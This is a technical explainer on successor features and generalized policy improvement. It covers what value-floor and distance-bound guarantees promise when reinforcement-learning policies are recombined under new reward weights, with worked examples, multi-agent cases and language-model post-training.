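# What is guaranteed when policies are recombined under new reward weights

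## Policies, reward weights and kinds of guarantee

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a numerical reward that measures how well it did, and adjusts its behavior to collect more. The reward usually combines several concerns, such as speed and fuel use for a vehicle or helpfulness and brevity for a chatbot, and someone has to choose how much weight each one gets. Those weights can change after training. An agent may then have several policies, each trained under one weighting, and have to act under a weighting that none of them was trained on.

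Retraining would solve the problem, but it is slow and uses more resources. The alternative is to build a new policy immediately from the existing ones. For some ways of doing this, researchers have proved theorems about how well the recombined policy must perform, which hold before the agent acts under the new weights. The definitions behind these theorems largely determine what they can guarantee.

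### States, actions and values

The standard model of an agent and its surroundings is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some *state* s, the current situation, and picks an *action* a. The *dynamics* give the probability of each next state s′, and the step yields a reward r. A *policy* π gives the probability of each action in each state. A *discount factor* γ, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps further off counts about 35% as much. The *return* is the discounted sum of all rewards from now on.

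The *action-value* Q^π(s, a) is the average return from taking action a in state s and following π from then on. The first action need not be one that π would choose, so Q^π is useful for comparing actions.

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, the paper behind the classic theorems, keep the states, actions, dynamics and discount factor fixed and let only the reward change. They write the reward as a weighted sum:

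r(s, a, s′) = φ(s, a, s′)·w

Here φ is a list of *reward features*, the quantities the agent measures at each step, and w is a list of *weights* that set how much each feature counts. The dot product multiplies each feature by its weight and adds the results. Changing w defines a new task in the same world.

### One stored vector for every weighting

Put this reward into the definition of Q, writing φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ for the features met at successive steps:

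Q^π(s, a) = E[φ₁·w + γ φ₂·w + γ² φ₃·w + …]

= E[φ₁ + γ φ₂ + γ² φ₃ + …]·w = ψ^π(s, a)·w

E is the average over everything that might happen when the agent follows π. Since w is the same at every step, it can be moved outside the average, which is all the proof requires. The vector ψ holds the policy's *successor features*, with one entry for the expected discounted total of each reward feature. These do not depend on w, so an agent that has stored ψ for a policy can compute that policy's value under any weights with one multiplication per feature.

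Barreto, Hou and colleagues (2020), in *Fast reinforcement learning through the composition of behaviours*, illustrate this with a commute. One route to the office has length 4 and passes a cafe whose coffee rates 3 and whose food rates 5. A commuter who is late and has already eaten might put weights of −1.5 on distance, 1 on coffee and 0 on food, which makes the route worth −6 + 3 + 0 = −3. On a hungry day the weight on food rises to 1, and the same route is worth −6 + 3 + 5 = 2. An agent that has stored the route's length and ratings can compute the new value without walking the route again, which it could not do from the total of −3 alone.

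Learning ψ requires no new method, because each entry is an ordinary value with one feature in place of the reward. The linear form of the reward is more questionable, because any new reward has to be a weighted sum of features the agent was already tracking. Barreto and colleagues (2016) call this form unrestrictive because one of the features could be the reward itself, which is true for any reward known in advance but doesn't help much with a new one. When a new reward isn't quite a weighted sum of the features, the agent can use the weights that fit it best by least squares, as Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*. The values are then approximate, and the error carries over into whatever the agent builds on them.

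Successor features generalize the *successor representation*, which Dayan (1993) introduced in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*. For each pair of states, the successor representation records how often, with discounting, the agent can expect to visit the second after starting from the first. Multiplying these visit counts by the reward in each state and summing gives the value of the policy. Successor features replace the visit counts with totals of features, so the method no longer needs an entry for every state. If the features only indicate which state the agent is in, successor features are identical to Dayan's representation. Barreto and colleagues acknowledge that the identity Q = ψ·w had already appeared under other names, and that Mehta and colleagues had used something close to it in 2008 to choose among stored policies. In the 2008 method, the agent chose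 one policy at the start and kept to it.

In all these versions, ψ is specific to one policy, which is an important limitation for recombination. *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a small maze. From the same starting square, the expected discounted number of visits to one square on the shortest path is 0.16 if the agent wanders at random and 0.66 if it follows the best policy. So the stored vector gives the correct value of the old behavior under new weights, but it does not give the best behavior under those weights, which may visit different places. The vector also becomes inaccurate if the dynamics change.

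### A language model as a policy

A language model fits these definitions well. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) defines the state as the prompt x plus all the tokens (words or pieces of words) generated so far, and the action as the next token. The dynamics are trivial, since each chosen token is added to the end of the text until a special end token stops the process. The model is a policy in the sense above because it gives a probability for each possible next token. The probability of a whole response y is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

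This setting differs from the textbook case in two ways. Rewards are not discounted (γ = 1), so their sum stays finite only because every response ends, in practice because its length is capped. The reward also typically comes only once, at the last token, when a scoring procedure rates the finished response. Han and Hu remark that the value of an unfinished response is often difficult to estimate, because that requires learning a separate value function over unfinished texts, and training methods commonly use the final reward instead. A post-trained language model therefore usually comes without the Q or ψ that the classic theory assumes.

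The entire response can also be treated as one action. *CPGD* (2025) lists this "response-level" formulation and the token-level one as the two in wide use. With a single action there are no later steps to predict, so ψ is just the features of the response. The choice matters because the best-known formula in post-training is simple for whole responses and much less simple for tokens.

### The post-training objective and its solution

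Post-training is the stage that turns a model of text in general into an assistant. In its usual form it does not simply maximize reward. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, state the objective as

maximize E[R(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where R is the reward for a response and π_ref is the *reference model*, the model from which this stage of training starts. The *KL divergence* measures how far one probability distribution is from another: here it is the average, over responses drawn from the new policy, of the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they part. The number β sets the price of departure. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for paying it. The reward usually comes from a learned model that is accurate only on text like the text it saw in training, and without a penalty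 the policy may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the objective to work in control theory by Kappen and Todorov in the 2000s, which Ziegler and colleagues adapted to language models in 2019. Its appeal is that the best policy has a closed form:

π_R(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. π_R is optimal because, for each prompt, the objective equals β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π_R). The first term does not depend on π, and the second reaches its maximum, zero, when π and π_R are the same. As *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) notes, a policy therefore falls short of the best penalized score by exactly β times its KL divergence from π_R.

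*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states that as β shrinks, the policy concentrates on the highest-reward responses among those the reference model supports. Suppose the reference model gives a probability of 0.9 to a response with reward 0 and 0.1 to a response with reward 1. The policy gives the better response a probability of 0.23 when β = 1, 0.86 when β = 0.25, and nearly 1 when β = 0.1. If the reference model had given that response zero probability, it would have stayed at zero for every β.

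When the reward is a weighted sum of features, R = w·φ, the weights appear in the exponent of the policy formula. Adding rewards then amounts to multiplying probabilities, and probability mixing relies on this. But the formula applies to complete responses, while a model samples token by token. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* gives the token-level version, in which an optimal action-value replaces the raw reward in the exponent. That action-value is a kind of average of exp(R/β) over all the ways the reference model might finish the text. Computing it exactly is infeasible for all but very short responses.

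The formula describes an ideal endpoint that real training runs may not reach. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) studies what happens when a developer periodically replaces the reference model with the current policy. In theory, k rounds of this lead to the same optimum as one run with β divided by k. In the experiments, the two procedures matched on the learned reward, as the formula predicts, but repeated replacement did significantly better on the true reward, which the learned reward was meant to approximate.

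Not all developers keep the penalty. The report on the open model *Olmo 3* (2025) describes dropping it as common practice, says this allows freer updates, and found no resulting instability or over-optimization. *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) likewise sets β to zero for rewards that a fixed rule can check. But *Ring-Zero* (2026), on reinforcement learning for a trillion-parameter model, found that without the penalty the variety of outputs collapsed and the reward eventually crashed. These results don't really contradict each other, since the models, algorithms and scales differ. At β = 0, however, the objective no longer includes the reference model and the closed form no longer applies, so anyone who wants to rely on the closed form has to find out how the particular model was trained.

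### What a guarantee could promise

A guarantee about a recombined policy could be of at least four kinds. A *value floor* guarantees that, under the new weights, the policy earns at least as much total reward as each of its components. The second kind concerns closeness to the best possible policy, usually through a *distance bound*, which means that the shortfall grows at most in proportion to the distance between the new weights and the nearest trained ones. The third caps one feature, for instance by keeping the expected distance travelled below 5 regardless of what happens to the coffee. The fourth limits which situations and outputs occur, or how often.

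The two classic theorems, from the 2016 paper by Barreto and colleagues, are a value floor and a distance bound. Both concern the weighted total, which can rise even when one of its components gets worse. For example, the hungry commuter, with weights of −1.5, 1 and 1, could take a route of length 8 past two cafes, with coffee and food ratings that each add up to 8. This route is worth −12 + 8 + 8 = 4, against 2 for the old route, so the value floor holds comfortably even though the walk is twice as long. Even the best policy for the new weights could choose this route, so a perfect distance bound would not rule it out either.

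Giving a harmful feature a large negative weight does not guarantee that a policy will avoid it, because enough reward from other features can outweigh the penalty, and the new weights may reduce that penalty. ψ also records only expected values, so its damage component is the same for a policy that causes ten units of damage in one run out of ten as for one that causes a single unit in every run.

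Under a KL penalty, a response that has zero probability under the reference model stays impossible. This excludes very little for language models, and *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* assumes that the base model gives every sequence some positive probability. The penalty is larger for outputs that are rare under the reference model, but a high enough reward will outweigh it.

There are four main ways to get a policy for the new weights:

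- Generalized policy improvement (GPI) takes, in each state, the action with the highest value under any component policy.
- A single network can learn many weightings at once, with w among its inputs, and then receive the new w.
- Probability mixing multiplies the components' output probabilities, each raised to its weight, and rescales the result to sum to one.
- Parameter merging averages the numerical parameters of several trained networks into one network.

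## Why a recombined policy scores at least as well as its components

Generalized policy improvement (GPI) compares the component policies afresh in every state. If Q_i is the action-value of component i under the new weights, the recombined policy π is

π(s) = the action a with the largest max_i Q_i(s, a)

Barreto and colleagues proved that when the component values are exact, the recombined policy π earns at least as much as every component from every starting state. The guarantee holds even for weights nobody anticipated, but its assumptions are easily violated, especially when several agents act together.

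### An example with three states

Suppose a world has a discount factor of 0.9 and two reward features. In the starting state S, action b yields features (0, 1) and ends the episode, while action a yields (1, 0) and leads to state A. In A, "stop" yields (0.1, 0) and ends the episode, while "cross" yields (0, 0) and leads to state H. The only action in H yields (0, 1) and ends the episode.

Policy 1, which is best for weights (1, 0), takes a and then stops, for a return of 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 1.09. Policy 2, which is best for weights (0, 1), takes b for a return of 1, because the route through H yields the same feature two steps later, when it is worth only 0.81. Policy 2 does not reach A from S, but it would cross if it were in A.

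Now the weights change to (0.5, 0.5). The agent multiplies its stored successor features by the new weights:

| Choice | ψ under policy 1 | ψ under policy 2 | New value, policy 1 | New value, policy 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a in S | (1.09, 0) | (1, 0.81) | 0.545 | 0.905 |
| b in S | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| stop in A | (0.1, 0) | (0.1, 0) | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| cross in A | (0, 0.9) | (0, 0.9) | 0.45 | 0.45 |

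Starting from S, policy 1 earns 0.545 and policy 2 earns 0.5. GPI takes a in S because taking a once and then following policy 2 is worth 0.905 (last column). In A, it crosses because crossing is worth 0.45 and the alternative is worth 0.05. This route earns 0.5 + 0.81 × 0.5 = 0.905 and passes through H, which neither component visits from S. An agent that chose the better component at the start and kept to it would earn only 0.545.

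With these weights, either policy alone would have been enough, because acting greedily on either one's values leads to the same route. But under weights of (0.4, 0.6), policy 1's values are 0.436 for a and 0.6 for b, so an agent with only policy 1 would take b and earn 0.6. Policy 2's value for a is 0.886, so an agent with both policies takes a and earns 0.886.

### The proof

The proof uses the *Bellman backup*, an operation that takes any table F of guesses about action-values and replaces each guess with one step of reward plus the discounted guess for the step after it:

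(TF)(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[F(s′, π(s′))]

Here r(s, a) is the average immediate reward, s′ is the next state and π is the recombined policy. The backup T has two standard properties. First, if every entry of F is at least as large as the matching entry of another table G, then every entry of TF is at least as large as the matching entry of TG. Second, repeated backups converge to Q^π, the true value of π, from any starting table, because each backup multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ.

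Let Q_max(s, a) be the largest of the component values Q_i(s, a). In general, Q_max is not the value of any policy, so it isn't obvious that an agent can earn it. The argument that it can has three steps.

1. In the next state s′, the recombined policy takes the action with the highest Q_max. So Q_max(s′, π(s′)) is at least Q_max(s′, π_i(s′)), where π_i(s′) is the action that component i would take. That in turn is at least Q_i(s′, π_i(s′)).
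2. Put this into one backup. (T Q_max)(s, a) is at least r(s, a) + γ E[Q_i(s′, π_i(s′))], which is just Q_i(s, a). Since this holds for every component, T Q_max is at least Q_max everywhere.
3. Apply the backup again and again. By the first property the tables can only rise: Q_max ≤ T Q_max ≤ T² Q_max ≤ …. By the second they converge to Q^π. Therefore Q^π(s, a) ≥ max_i Q_i(s, a) for every state and action.

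After k backups, each entry in the table is the return from taking action a, following the recombined policy for k steps, and then switching permanently to the component with the highest expected return from there. The proof shows that postponing the switch by one more step never lowers the return. It also holds for components that choose their actions at random, because an average of action values cannot exceed the largest one. With a single component, the result is Bellman's policy improvement theorem.

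The result is slightly stronger than a comparison between whole policies. In the example, it guarantees at least 0.905 for taking a in S, although neither component earns more than 0.545 from S. Such gains arise when different components are best in different states. If one component is best everywhere, GPI reduces to ordinary improvement of that component. Applying GPI again under the same weights gains nothing from the old components, because the recombined policy is already at least as good as all of them. GPI is therefore mainly useful when the weights change.

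Barreto and colleagues also state that a policy built from all the components does at least as well as one built from any subset. The theorem supports this for the guaranteed minimum, but adding a component can lower the actual return. In a modified version of the example, b leads to a new room, where policy 1 collects nothing and a third policy collects the most available, worth 0.6 as seen from S. In A, the third policy stops, as policy 1 does. With only policy 1 stored, the agent takes a, crosses, and earns 0.905. With the third policy added, b has a value of 0.6 against 0.545 for a, so the agent takes b and earns 0.6. This is still at least as much as either component earns, but less than the agent earned with only policy 1 stored.

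### What estimation errors cost

Real agents have only estimates of the component values. Suppose that every estimate is within ε of the true value, for every state, action and component. The guarantee then becomes

Q^π(s, a) ≥ max_i Q_i(s, a) − 2ε/(1 − γ)

The penalty comes from repeating the proof with the estimated maximum in place of the true one. The two maxima differ by at most ε. One backup of the estimated maximum can fall below the true maximum by up to γε, and so below the estimated maximum by up to (1 + γ)ε. Later backups repeat this loss with discounting, which adds up to (1 + γ)ε × (1 + γ + γ² + …) = (1 + γ)ε/(1 − γ). Returning from the estimated maximum to the true one costs another ε. The total is

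ε + (1 + γ)ε/(1 − γ) = 2ε/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 the penalty is 20ε, and with γ = 0.99 it is 200ε. The same penalty applies when an agent improves a single policy using approximate values, and for a given ε it does not grow with the number of components. But ε must be at least as large as the worst error in the whole collection, so adding a component can increase ε.

A small average error is not enough, because GPI picks the action with the highest estimate and so tends to pick overestimated actions. Suppose that in the example the agent estimates the value of b in S under policy 1 as 0.95, when the true value is 0.5, and that its other seven values for S and A are exact. It takes b and earns 0.5, less than the 0.545 it would have earned by following policy 1. The average error is only about 0.06, but ε is 0.45 and the penalty is 9, far more than any return in the example. Policy 1 never takes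 b in S, so data from running policy 1 would never reveal the mistake.

Barreto and colleagues recognized this danger. In their navigation experiments, the agent kept training the component whose estimate had determined its action, so that it would not keep acting on an overestimate indefinitely. This can help only after the agent has started acting under the new weights, and by then a bad choice may already have done harm.

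The proof requires accurate values under the new reward, unchanged dynamics, and a single decision maker whose chosen action is the one carried out. The components don't have to be optimal for any weighting. Barreto, Borsa and colleagues (2018), in *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement*, note that they can be arbitrary policies. The proof also doesn't use the weighted-sum form of the reward. That form saves computation, since without it, evaluating every old policy again could take as much effort as training a new one.

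### The first experiments

Barreto and colleagues tested the method in two simulated environments. In the first, an agent moved through four rooms to reach a goal in the farthest one. On the way it could pick up 12 objects of three classes, each class worth between −1 and 1. The class values changed every 20,000 steps, for a total of 250 tasks. The agent stored its successor features at the end of each task and used GPI over the whole collection in the next task.

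The recombination method's average return was more than 100% higher than that of probabilistic policy reuse, an older method that also draws on previously learned policies. Policy reuse scored around 100% higher than ordinary Q-learning, which started from scratch on every task. Versions of the recombination method that learned their reward features from data in the first 20 tasks also did well, so the advantage did not depend on hand-made features. Performance declined gradually when the experimenters added noise and irrelevant features.

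These figures reflect both GPI and continued learning, since the agent kept training throughout each task. Switching GPI off helps separate the two effects. Without it, the agent still carried its latest successor features from task to task and at first outperformed policy reuse. Policy reuse eventually reached the same level, but the agent with GPI stayed ahead of both. Most of the lasting advantage therefore seems to come from recombination.

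The second environment was a simulated two-joint arm with 12 possible targets, and the agent trained on four of them. The reward features were the negated distances to all 12 targets, so a new target only required a new weight vector. As the agent trained on one target, its performance improved on all the others, including the eight for which it had no dedicated policy. This is closer to the situation in the theorem. However, neural networks estimated the values with an unknown error ε, so the experiment shows that GPI can work without a verified error bound but does not test the bound itself.

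### When the dynamics change

Even a perfect stored value can become wrong when the dynamics change, for instance when a floor becomes slippery. *Robust Successor Features* (Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues, 2026) derives a distance bound for GPI in this case, with additional terms for the change in dynamics.

One of these terms is small if at least one suitable component was trained under nearly the same dynamics. Another is small only if all components were, because any of them can have the highest value and so determine the action. Adding an irrelevant policy trained under very different dynamics can therefore make the recombined policy perform worse.

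With γ = 0.9, the bound no longer rules anything out once slightly more than half a percent of the probability moves to different next states, because the term for all components is then as large as the largest possible gap between two policies. In practice, the harm can be much milder than this worst case. Nikulski and colleagues trained agents on a 3-by-4 grid where moves went in the intended direction either 65% or 95% of the time, and tested them across the whole range in between. A method that represented the dynamics explicitly picked the best action in 93.6% of states on average, compared with 86.7% for a method trained in the same environments without any representation of the dynamics.

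### Teams whose members recombine separately

In a team, the dynamics each agent faces include its teammates' behavior, so they can change even when the physical world does not. Zhao and Li (2026), in *Is Per-Agent Policy Composition Safe?*, studied teams that share a collection of joint policies, each specifying what every member does. Several earlier methods let each agent apply GPI to its own part of the collection. The agent's stored value for an action is then calculated as if its teammates follow the same joint policy. Once the teammates also start recombining policies, they may no longer do so, which makes the value out of date.

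Zhao and Li proved with a small example that this can break the value floor. Two agents each choose action 0 or 1, twice. Each agent's reward depends only on its own action and the current state, but the second state depends on whether their first actions matched. Under the test weights, the rewards are:

| State | Agent 1, action 0 | Agent 1, action 1 | Agent 2, action 0 | Agent 2, action 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
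| Start | 33 | 48 | 56 | 94 |
| After matching actions | 36 | 60 | 119 | 84 |
| After different actions | 101 | 27 | 59 | 34 |

In the better of two stored joint policies, agent 1 starts with action 0 and agent 2 with action 1. These actions differ, and both agents then take action 0. The team earns 33 + 94 + 101 + 59 = 287, compared with 213 under the other policy.

When the agents recombine separately, agent 1 expects agent 2 to begin with action 1, as in the stored policies. It therefore values its own action 0 at 33 + 101 = 134 and action 1 at 84. Agent 2 expects agent 1 to begin with action 0, and values its own action 0 at 56 + 119 = 175 and action 1 at 153. Both therefore take action 0, and because their actions match, the team reaches the state that agent 1 did not expect. Agent 1 can earn at most 60 from there, so its total is 33 + 60 = 93 instead of 134. The team earns 268, which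 is 19 less than the better stored policy earns.

The team's score of 268 is below the better stored policy's but above the weaker one's 213, although Zhao and Li describe it as worse than every stored policy. Their description would be correct if the weaker policy were removed. The better policy provides all the highest values in the example, so the agents would make the same choices and the team would score worse than the only policy left.

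A central controller applying GPI to pairs of actions, with the same two stored policies, would earn 321, the highest return possible. The loss therefore comes from the agents choosing their actions separately. Stale values don't always lead to a loss, but when they don't, it is by luck. In a companion example, the team earns 6.2, compared with 4.2 for its best stored policy, even though one agent acted on a value that turned out to be wrong.

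The guarantee holds again if two conditions are met: the agents can find the best joint action by each choosing its own best action separately, and the stored values remain correct for the resulting joint policy. In the example with returns of 287 and 268, the first condition holds because every state has a single best pair of actions, but the second fails. Both hold when no agent's actions affect another agent's state or rewards. The team is then a set of separate single-agent problems, and the GPI theorem applies to each one.

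When agents do affect each other, Zhao and Li prove that a *synchronized* rule still scores at least as well as its components. In each state, the whole team switches to the stored joint policy with the highest value from there. The team then acts as a single decision maker choosing among the joint actions of its stored policies, so essentially the same proof applies. In the example, the team would keep its 287. However, the rule can't combine different agents' parts from different policies, so it is poorly suited to tasks in which the agents have different weights. It also needs correct values for the joint policies, which matters in the experiments.

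### What happened to teams in simulation

The first test was a 5-by-5 grid where two agents collected resources for 40 steps. In one version, both agents wanted the same region. If they headed for the same cell, they collided with a probability set by the experimenters, and a collision blocked an agent and cost it 2 points. The average team returns were:

| Collision probability | Separate recombination | Synchronized rule | Central GPI | Retrained for the task |
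|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38.77 | 31.52 | 32.59 | 37.56 |
| 0.5 | 21.04 | 31.27 | 30.65 | 31.08 |
| 1 | 7.07 | 31.24 | 28.62 | 30.33 |

With five agents and certain collisions, separate recombination fell to −37.00, while the synchronized rule earned 47.29. The synchronized rule is safer, but it earns less when agents do not get in each other's way. In a version where two agents had different target regions, separate recombination earned about 38 at every collision probability and the synchronized rule only about 23.

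Zhao and Li present the fall from 38.77 to 7.07 as the failure that their proof predicts, but their other results suggest an additional cause. The collision penalty was not among the reward features, so no stored value included it. When they added a joint policy that sends both agents into the contested region, the synchronized rule chose it and earned 38.72, 21.18 and 7.08 at the three collision probabilities, almost exactly the returns of separate recombination. At the highest probability, another policy in the same collection had a return of 31.24. A penalty missing from the features can therefore cause a fall this large even when the whole team follows one policy. The two-agent example is much clearer evidence about stale values than the grid.

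The second test controlled simulated traffic signals at 196 intersections on a Manhattan street grid, with queue length, waiting time, pressure and speed as features. Cars backing up from one intersection affect its neighbors, so the condition for separate recombination fails by construction. The two rules still scored nearly the same. With the same weights everywhere, separate recombination scored 2009 and the synchronized rule 1993. With different weights at each intersection, they scored 1515 and 1527, and Zhao and Li do not claim that either rule was better. These results suggest that losing the guarantee need not reduce performance much.

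The synchronized rule's guarantee did not quite hold in this test. The rule scored 2032 with one stored policy, which it could only follow, and 1993 with five, about 2% less. If the values were exact, the return they measure could not drop like this, so the likely cause is error in the estimated values.

A third method did better than both. Zhao and Li trained a small network in advance, over many weightings, to choose which stored policy each agent should follow. It scored 2165 with shared weights and 1650 with different ones. With shared weights, the average wait was 6.6 seconds, compared with 10.35 under separate recombination and 11.95 under the synchronized rule. The network had learned from the team's actual rewards, including effects that the stored values leave out. This advantage is empirical, and no theorem guarantees the network a minimum value.

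Having an opponent can also weaken the guarantee. *Successor Features for Transfer in Alternating Markov Games* (Amatya, Ren and colleagues, 2025) extends GPI to games in which two players take turns and one player's gain is the other's loss. For each action, the player finds the lowest value over all the opponent's replies and all stored policies, then takes the action for which that value is highest. The paper describes the resulting policy as no worse than any stored policy, but its theorem guarantees only the value of the worst one, minus the usual 2ε/(1 − γ). In a pursuit game on a 5-by-5 grid, the method helped more when the exit moved by one square than when it moved to the far side. After the one-square move, and before any retraining, the method's values differed from those of a fully trained baseline by 0.07 on average, compared with 0.535 for an untrained learner. After the move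 to the far side, the differences were 0.621 and 0.87.

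## How far the recombined policy can fall short of the best one

The value floor compares the recombined policy only with its components, which may all be poor under the new weights. The second theorem of Barreto and colleagues compares it with the best policy that any amount of training could find. Let w be the new weights, w_j the weights for which component j is optimal, φ_max the length of the longest feature vector anywhere in the world, and ε the worst error in the estimated values. Then, for every state and action,

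Q*(s, a) − Q^π(s, a) ≤ 2/(1 − γ) × (φ_max · min_j ‖w − w_j‖ + ε)

Here Q* is the value under the best policy for w, and ‖w − w_j‖ is the straight-line distance between the two weight vectors. The value floor holds for any component policies, but this distance bound holds only if each one is optimal for its own weights.

### Why nearby weights give similar returns

Suppose the rewards in two tasks never differ by more than δ on any step. The proof compares the new task with the nearest component's task.

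1. Any fixed policy's value differs between the two tasks by at most δ + γδ + γ²δ + … = δ/(1 − γ).
2. The best achievable values also differ by at most δ/(1 − γ), because the best policy for one task loses no more than that when it moves to the other.
3. The component is the best policy in its own task. In the new task its value may be lower by δ/(1 − γ), and the best achievable value may be higher by the same amount, so it falls short by at most 2δ/(1 − γ).
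4. The difference in reward is φ·(w − w_j). A dot product is never larger than the product of the two lengths, so δ is at most φ_max‖w − w_j‖.
5. By the GPI theorem, the recombined policy earns at least as much as this component, minus 2ε/(1 − γ).

Only the last step involves recombination. An agent that followed only the component with the nearest weights would have the same guarantee, without the ε. The bound therefore doesn't include any gain from combining several components with GPI.

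### The bound in numbers

In the three-state example from the previous section, the new weights were (0.5, 0.5). Both trained weightings, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are 0.707 away from them, and the longest feature vector has length 1. With γ = 0.9 and exact values, the bound on the shortfall is 20 × 0.707 = 14.1. The actual shortfall is 0, because the best possible return is 0.905 and GPI achieves it. No policy in this example has a negative return, so even the worst one falls short by at most 0.905, and the bound doesn't rule out any policy.

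Most of the 14.1 bound comes from worst cases that do not arise here. Step 4 allows for a feature vector that points exactly in the direction of the weight change. Using the largest actual difference in reward, 0.5, reduces the bound to 10. The factor 1/(1 − γ) assumes this difference occurs on every step forever, but an episode here has at most three steps, whose discounts add up to 2.71. Replacing the factor with this sum reduces the bound from 10 to 2.71. Step 3 assumes that the component's value falls and the best achievable value rises, both by the maximum. Policy 1 is actually only 0.36 short of the best return, which GPI achieves.

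The bound is weak even quite close to a trained weighting. The weights (0.97, 0.03) are 0.042 from (1, 0), and there the bound is 0.85, while the best return is 1.06. The bound also depends on things that have no effect on behavior. A single state with a feature vector of length 10 would make it ten times larger, even if no sensible policy visits that state. Doubling all the weights leaves the best policy unchanged, but (2, 0) is at distance 1 from (1, 0), so the bound is 20 for a task the agent has already solved. Rescaling the weights before comparing them avoids this last problem.

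But the formula can't be improved much, because the shortfall in some worlds comes close to the limit it gives. One such world has two rooms, X and Y, and two features, the second of which is always zero. In X, staying yields a first feature of −0.99 and moving to Y yields −1. In Y, staying yields 1 and moving back yields −1. Under trained weights of (0, 1), every reward is zero, so every policy is optimal, including one that stays in X and returns there whenever it is in Y.

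Now the weights change to (0.1, 1). In X, the stored values are −0.99 for staying and −0.992 for moving, because the value for moving is calculated as if the agent will come straight back. GPI therefore stays in X forever and earns −0.99. Moving to Y and staying there would earn 0.8, so the shortfall is 1.79. The bound is 2.

Nemecek and Parr (2021) also conclude, in *Policy Caches with Successor Features*, that the bound is not far from the best one possible from the reward functions alone. A much tighter bound has to use information about what an agent can reach.

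### Uses of a loose bound

The theorem does establish that the shortfall from the best return goes to zero as the new weights approach trained ones, apart from estimation error. Developers can also use it to choose which weightings to train on. Barreto and colleagues propose covering the relevant part of weight space with balls around trained weightings, small enough that every new weighting has a trained one nearby. Following this proposal literally can require far more policies than necessary. To guarantee a shortfall of at most 0.1 in the three-state example, every new weighting has to be within 0.005 of a trained one. That takes 142 policies on the line from (1, 0) to (0, 1), although the two original policies already give the best return everywhere on that line.

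The bound can also help an agent decide what to keep in memory. The agent can store a new set of successor features only if its weights are further than some threshold from all the stored weights. If memory is full, it can overwrite the set whose weights are nearest to the new ones. Both rules compare distances, so it matters less that the bound overstates the loss.

### Rewards that the features miss

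So far the new reward has been an exact weighted sum of the features. In 2018, Barreto and colleagues extended the theorem to arbitrary rewards. Let r be the true new reward, r_w the weighted sum that the agent uses in its place, and r_j the reward for which component j is optimal. The shortfall under the true reward is then at most

2/(1 − γ) × (‖r − r_w‖ + min_j ‖r_w − r_j‖ + ε)

where ‖·‖ is the largest difference in any state and for any action. The first term is the *reward misfit*. When it is zero, the formula leads back to the original theorem. Otherwise the bound grows in proportion to the misfit, so a reward that is nearly a weighted sum is nearly as safe as an exact one.

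Misfit can also break the value floor. Suppose that crossing from A to H in the three-state example gives a reward of −0.5, which no feature records. The features of crossing are (0, 0), so no weights can represent this reward, though the weights (0.5, 0.5) still fit every other reward exactly. GPI crosses as before and now earns 0.455, while policy 1, which stops in A, earns 0.545. The recombined policy therefore does worse than one of its components, even though every stored successor feature is correct. Its loss against the best policy is only 0.09, but the misfit adds 20 × 0.5 = 10 to the bound.

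The same paper suggests using the rewards of some training tasks as features. If there are as many of these tasks as original features, and their weight vectors are linearly independent, an agent can recover the original features from the rewards by solving linear equations, so no information is lost. With these features, the successor features are ordinary action-values, one for each training task. The misfit is small whenever the new reward is close to a weighted sum of the training rewards, which is easier to judge than whether an abstract list of features is complete.

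### Three sources of loss

Di Ventura and colleagues divide the possible shortfall into three parts, and use the same division to compare GPI with other methods. Inference error comes from the distance between the new weights and the nearest trained ones. Reward error comes from the part of the new reward that the features cannot express. Approximation error comes from imperfect successor features.

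Their theorem for GPI multiplies the library gap and the misfit by 2/(1 − γ), but it omits this factor from the learning error, which also needs it. Consider a world with one state, in which action 1 yields a reward of 1 and action 2 yields 0, with γ = 0.9. The only stored policy always takes action 1, so the true values of the two actions under that policy are 10 and 9. If the agent estimates them as 9.4 and 9.6, it takes action 2 forever and earns a return of 0 instead of 10. The library gap and the misfit are both zero and the learning error is 0.6, so the printed formula bounds the loss at 0.6. Including the factor raises the bound to 12.

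Di Ventura and colleagues then measured the three parts in a four-room grid of 104 squares, small enough to compute every quantity exactly. Each feature indicated whether the agent was in a particular block of squares, and each reward was highest at a goal and decreased with distance from it. There were 9 features when the blocks were 4 by 4 squares and 104 when each block was a single square.

As the blocks became smaller and the number of features grew, the reward misfit shrank. It disappeared when each block was a single square, because single squares can represent any reward that depends on location. The library gap grew, because a fixed number of stored policies had to cover a larger space of weights, and with many features it became the largest part of GPI's error.

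GPI had a much smaller learning error than two methods that fit a single model across all tasks, but the total error was similar for all three. The methods differ more in what a developer can know about the error beforehand. A new reward unlike the training rewards increases GPI's library gap, which a developer can compute from the weight vectors before the agent acts. In the single-model methods, such a reward increases the learning error, which is harder to check without knowing the right answer for the new task.

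### Bounds when the dynamics change

The bound of Nikulski and colleagues covers agents whose surroundings change along with the weights. Let κ_j be a cap on the change in next-state probabilities between component j's training environment and the new one. It adds up the absolute differences, so it runs from 0 for identical dynamics to 2 for dynamics with no next states in common. The shortfall is then at most 2/(1 − γ) times the sum of three terms:

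- φ_max · min_j (‖w − w_j‖ + κ_j‖w_j‖/(1 − γ)), for the most suitable component
- γ φ_max ‖w‖ · max_j κ_j/(1 − γ)², for the component with the most different dynamics
- the learning error

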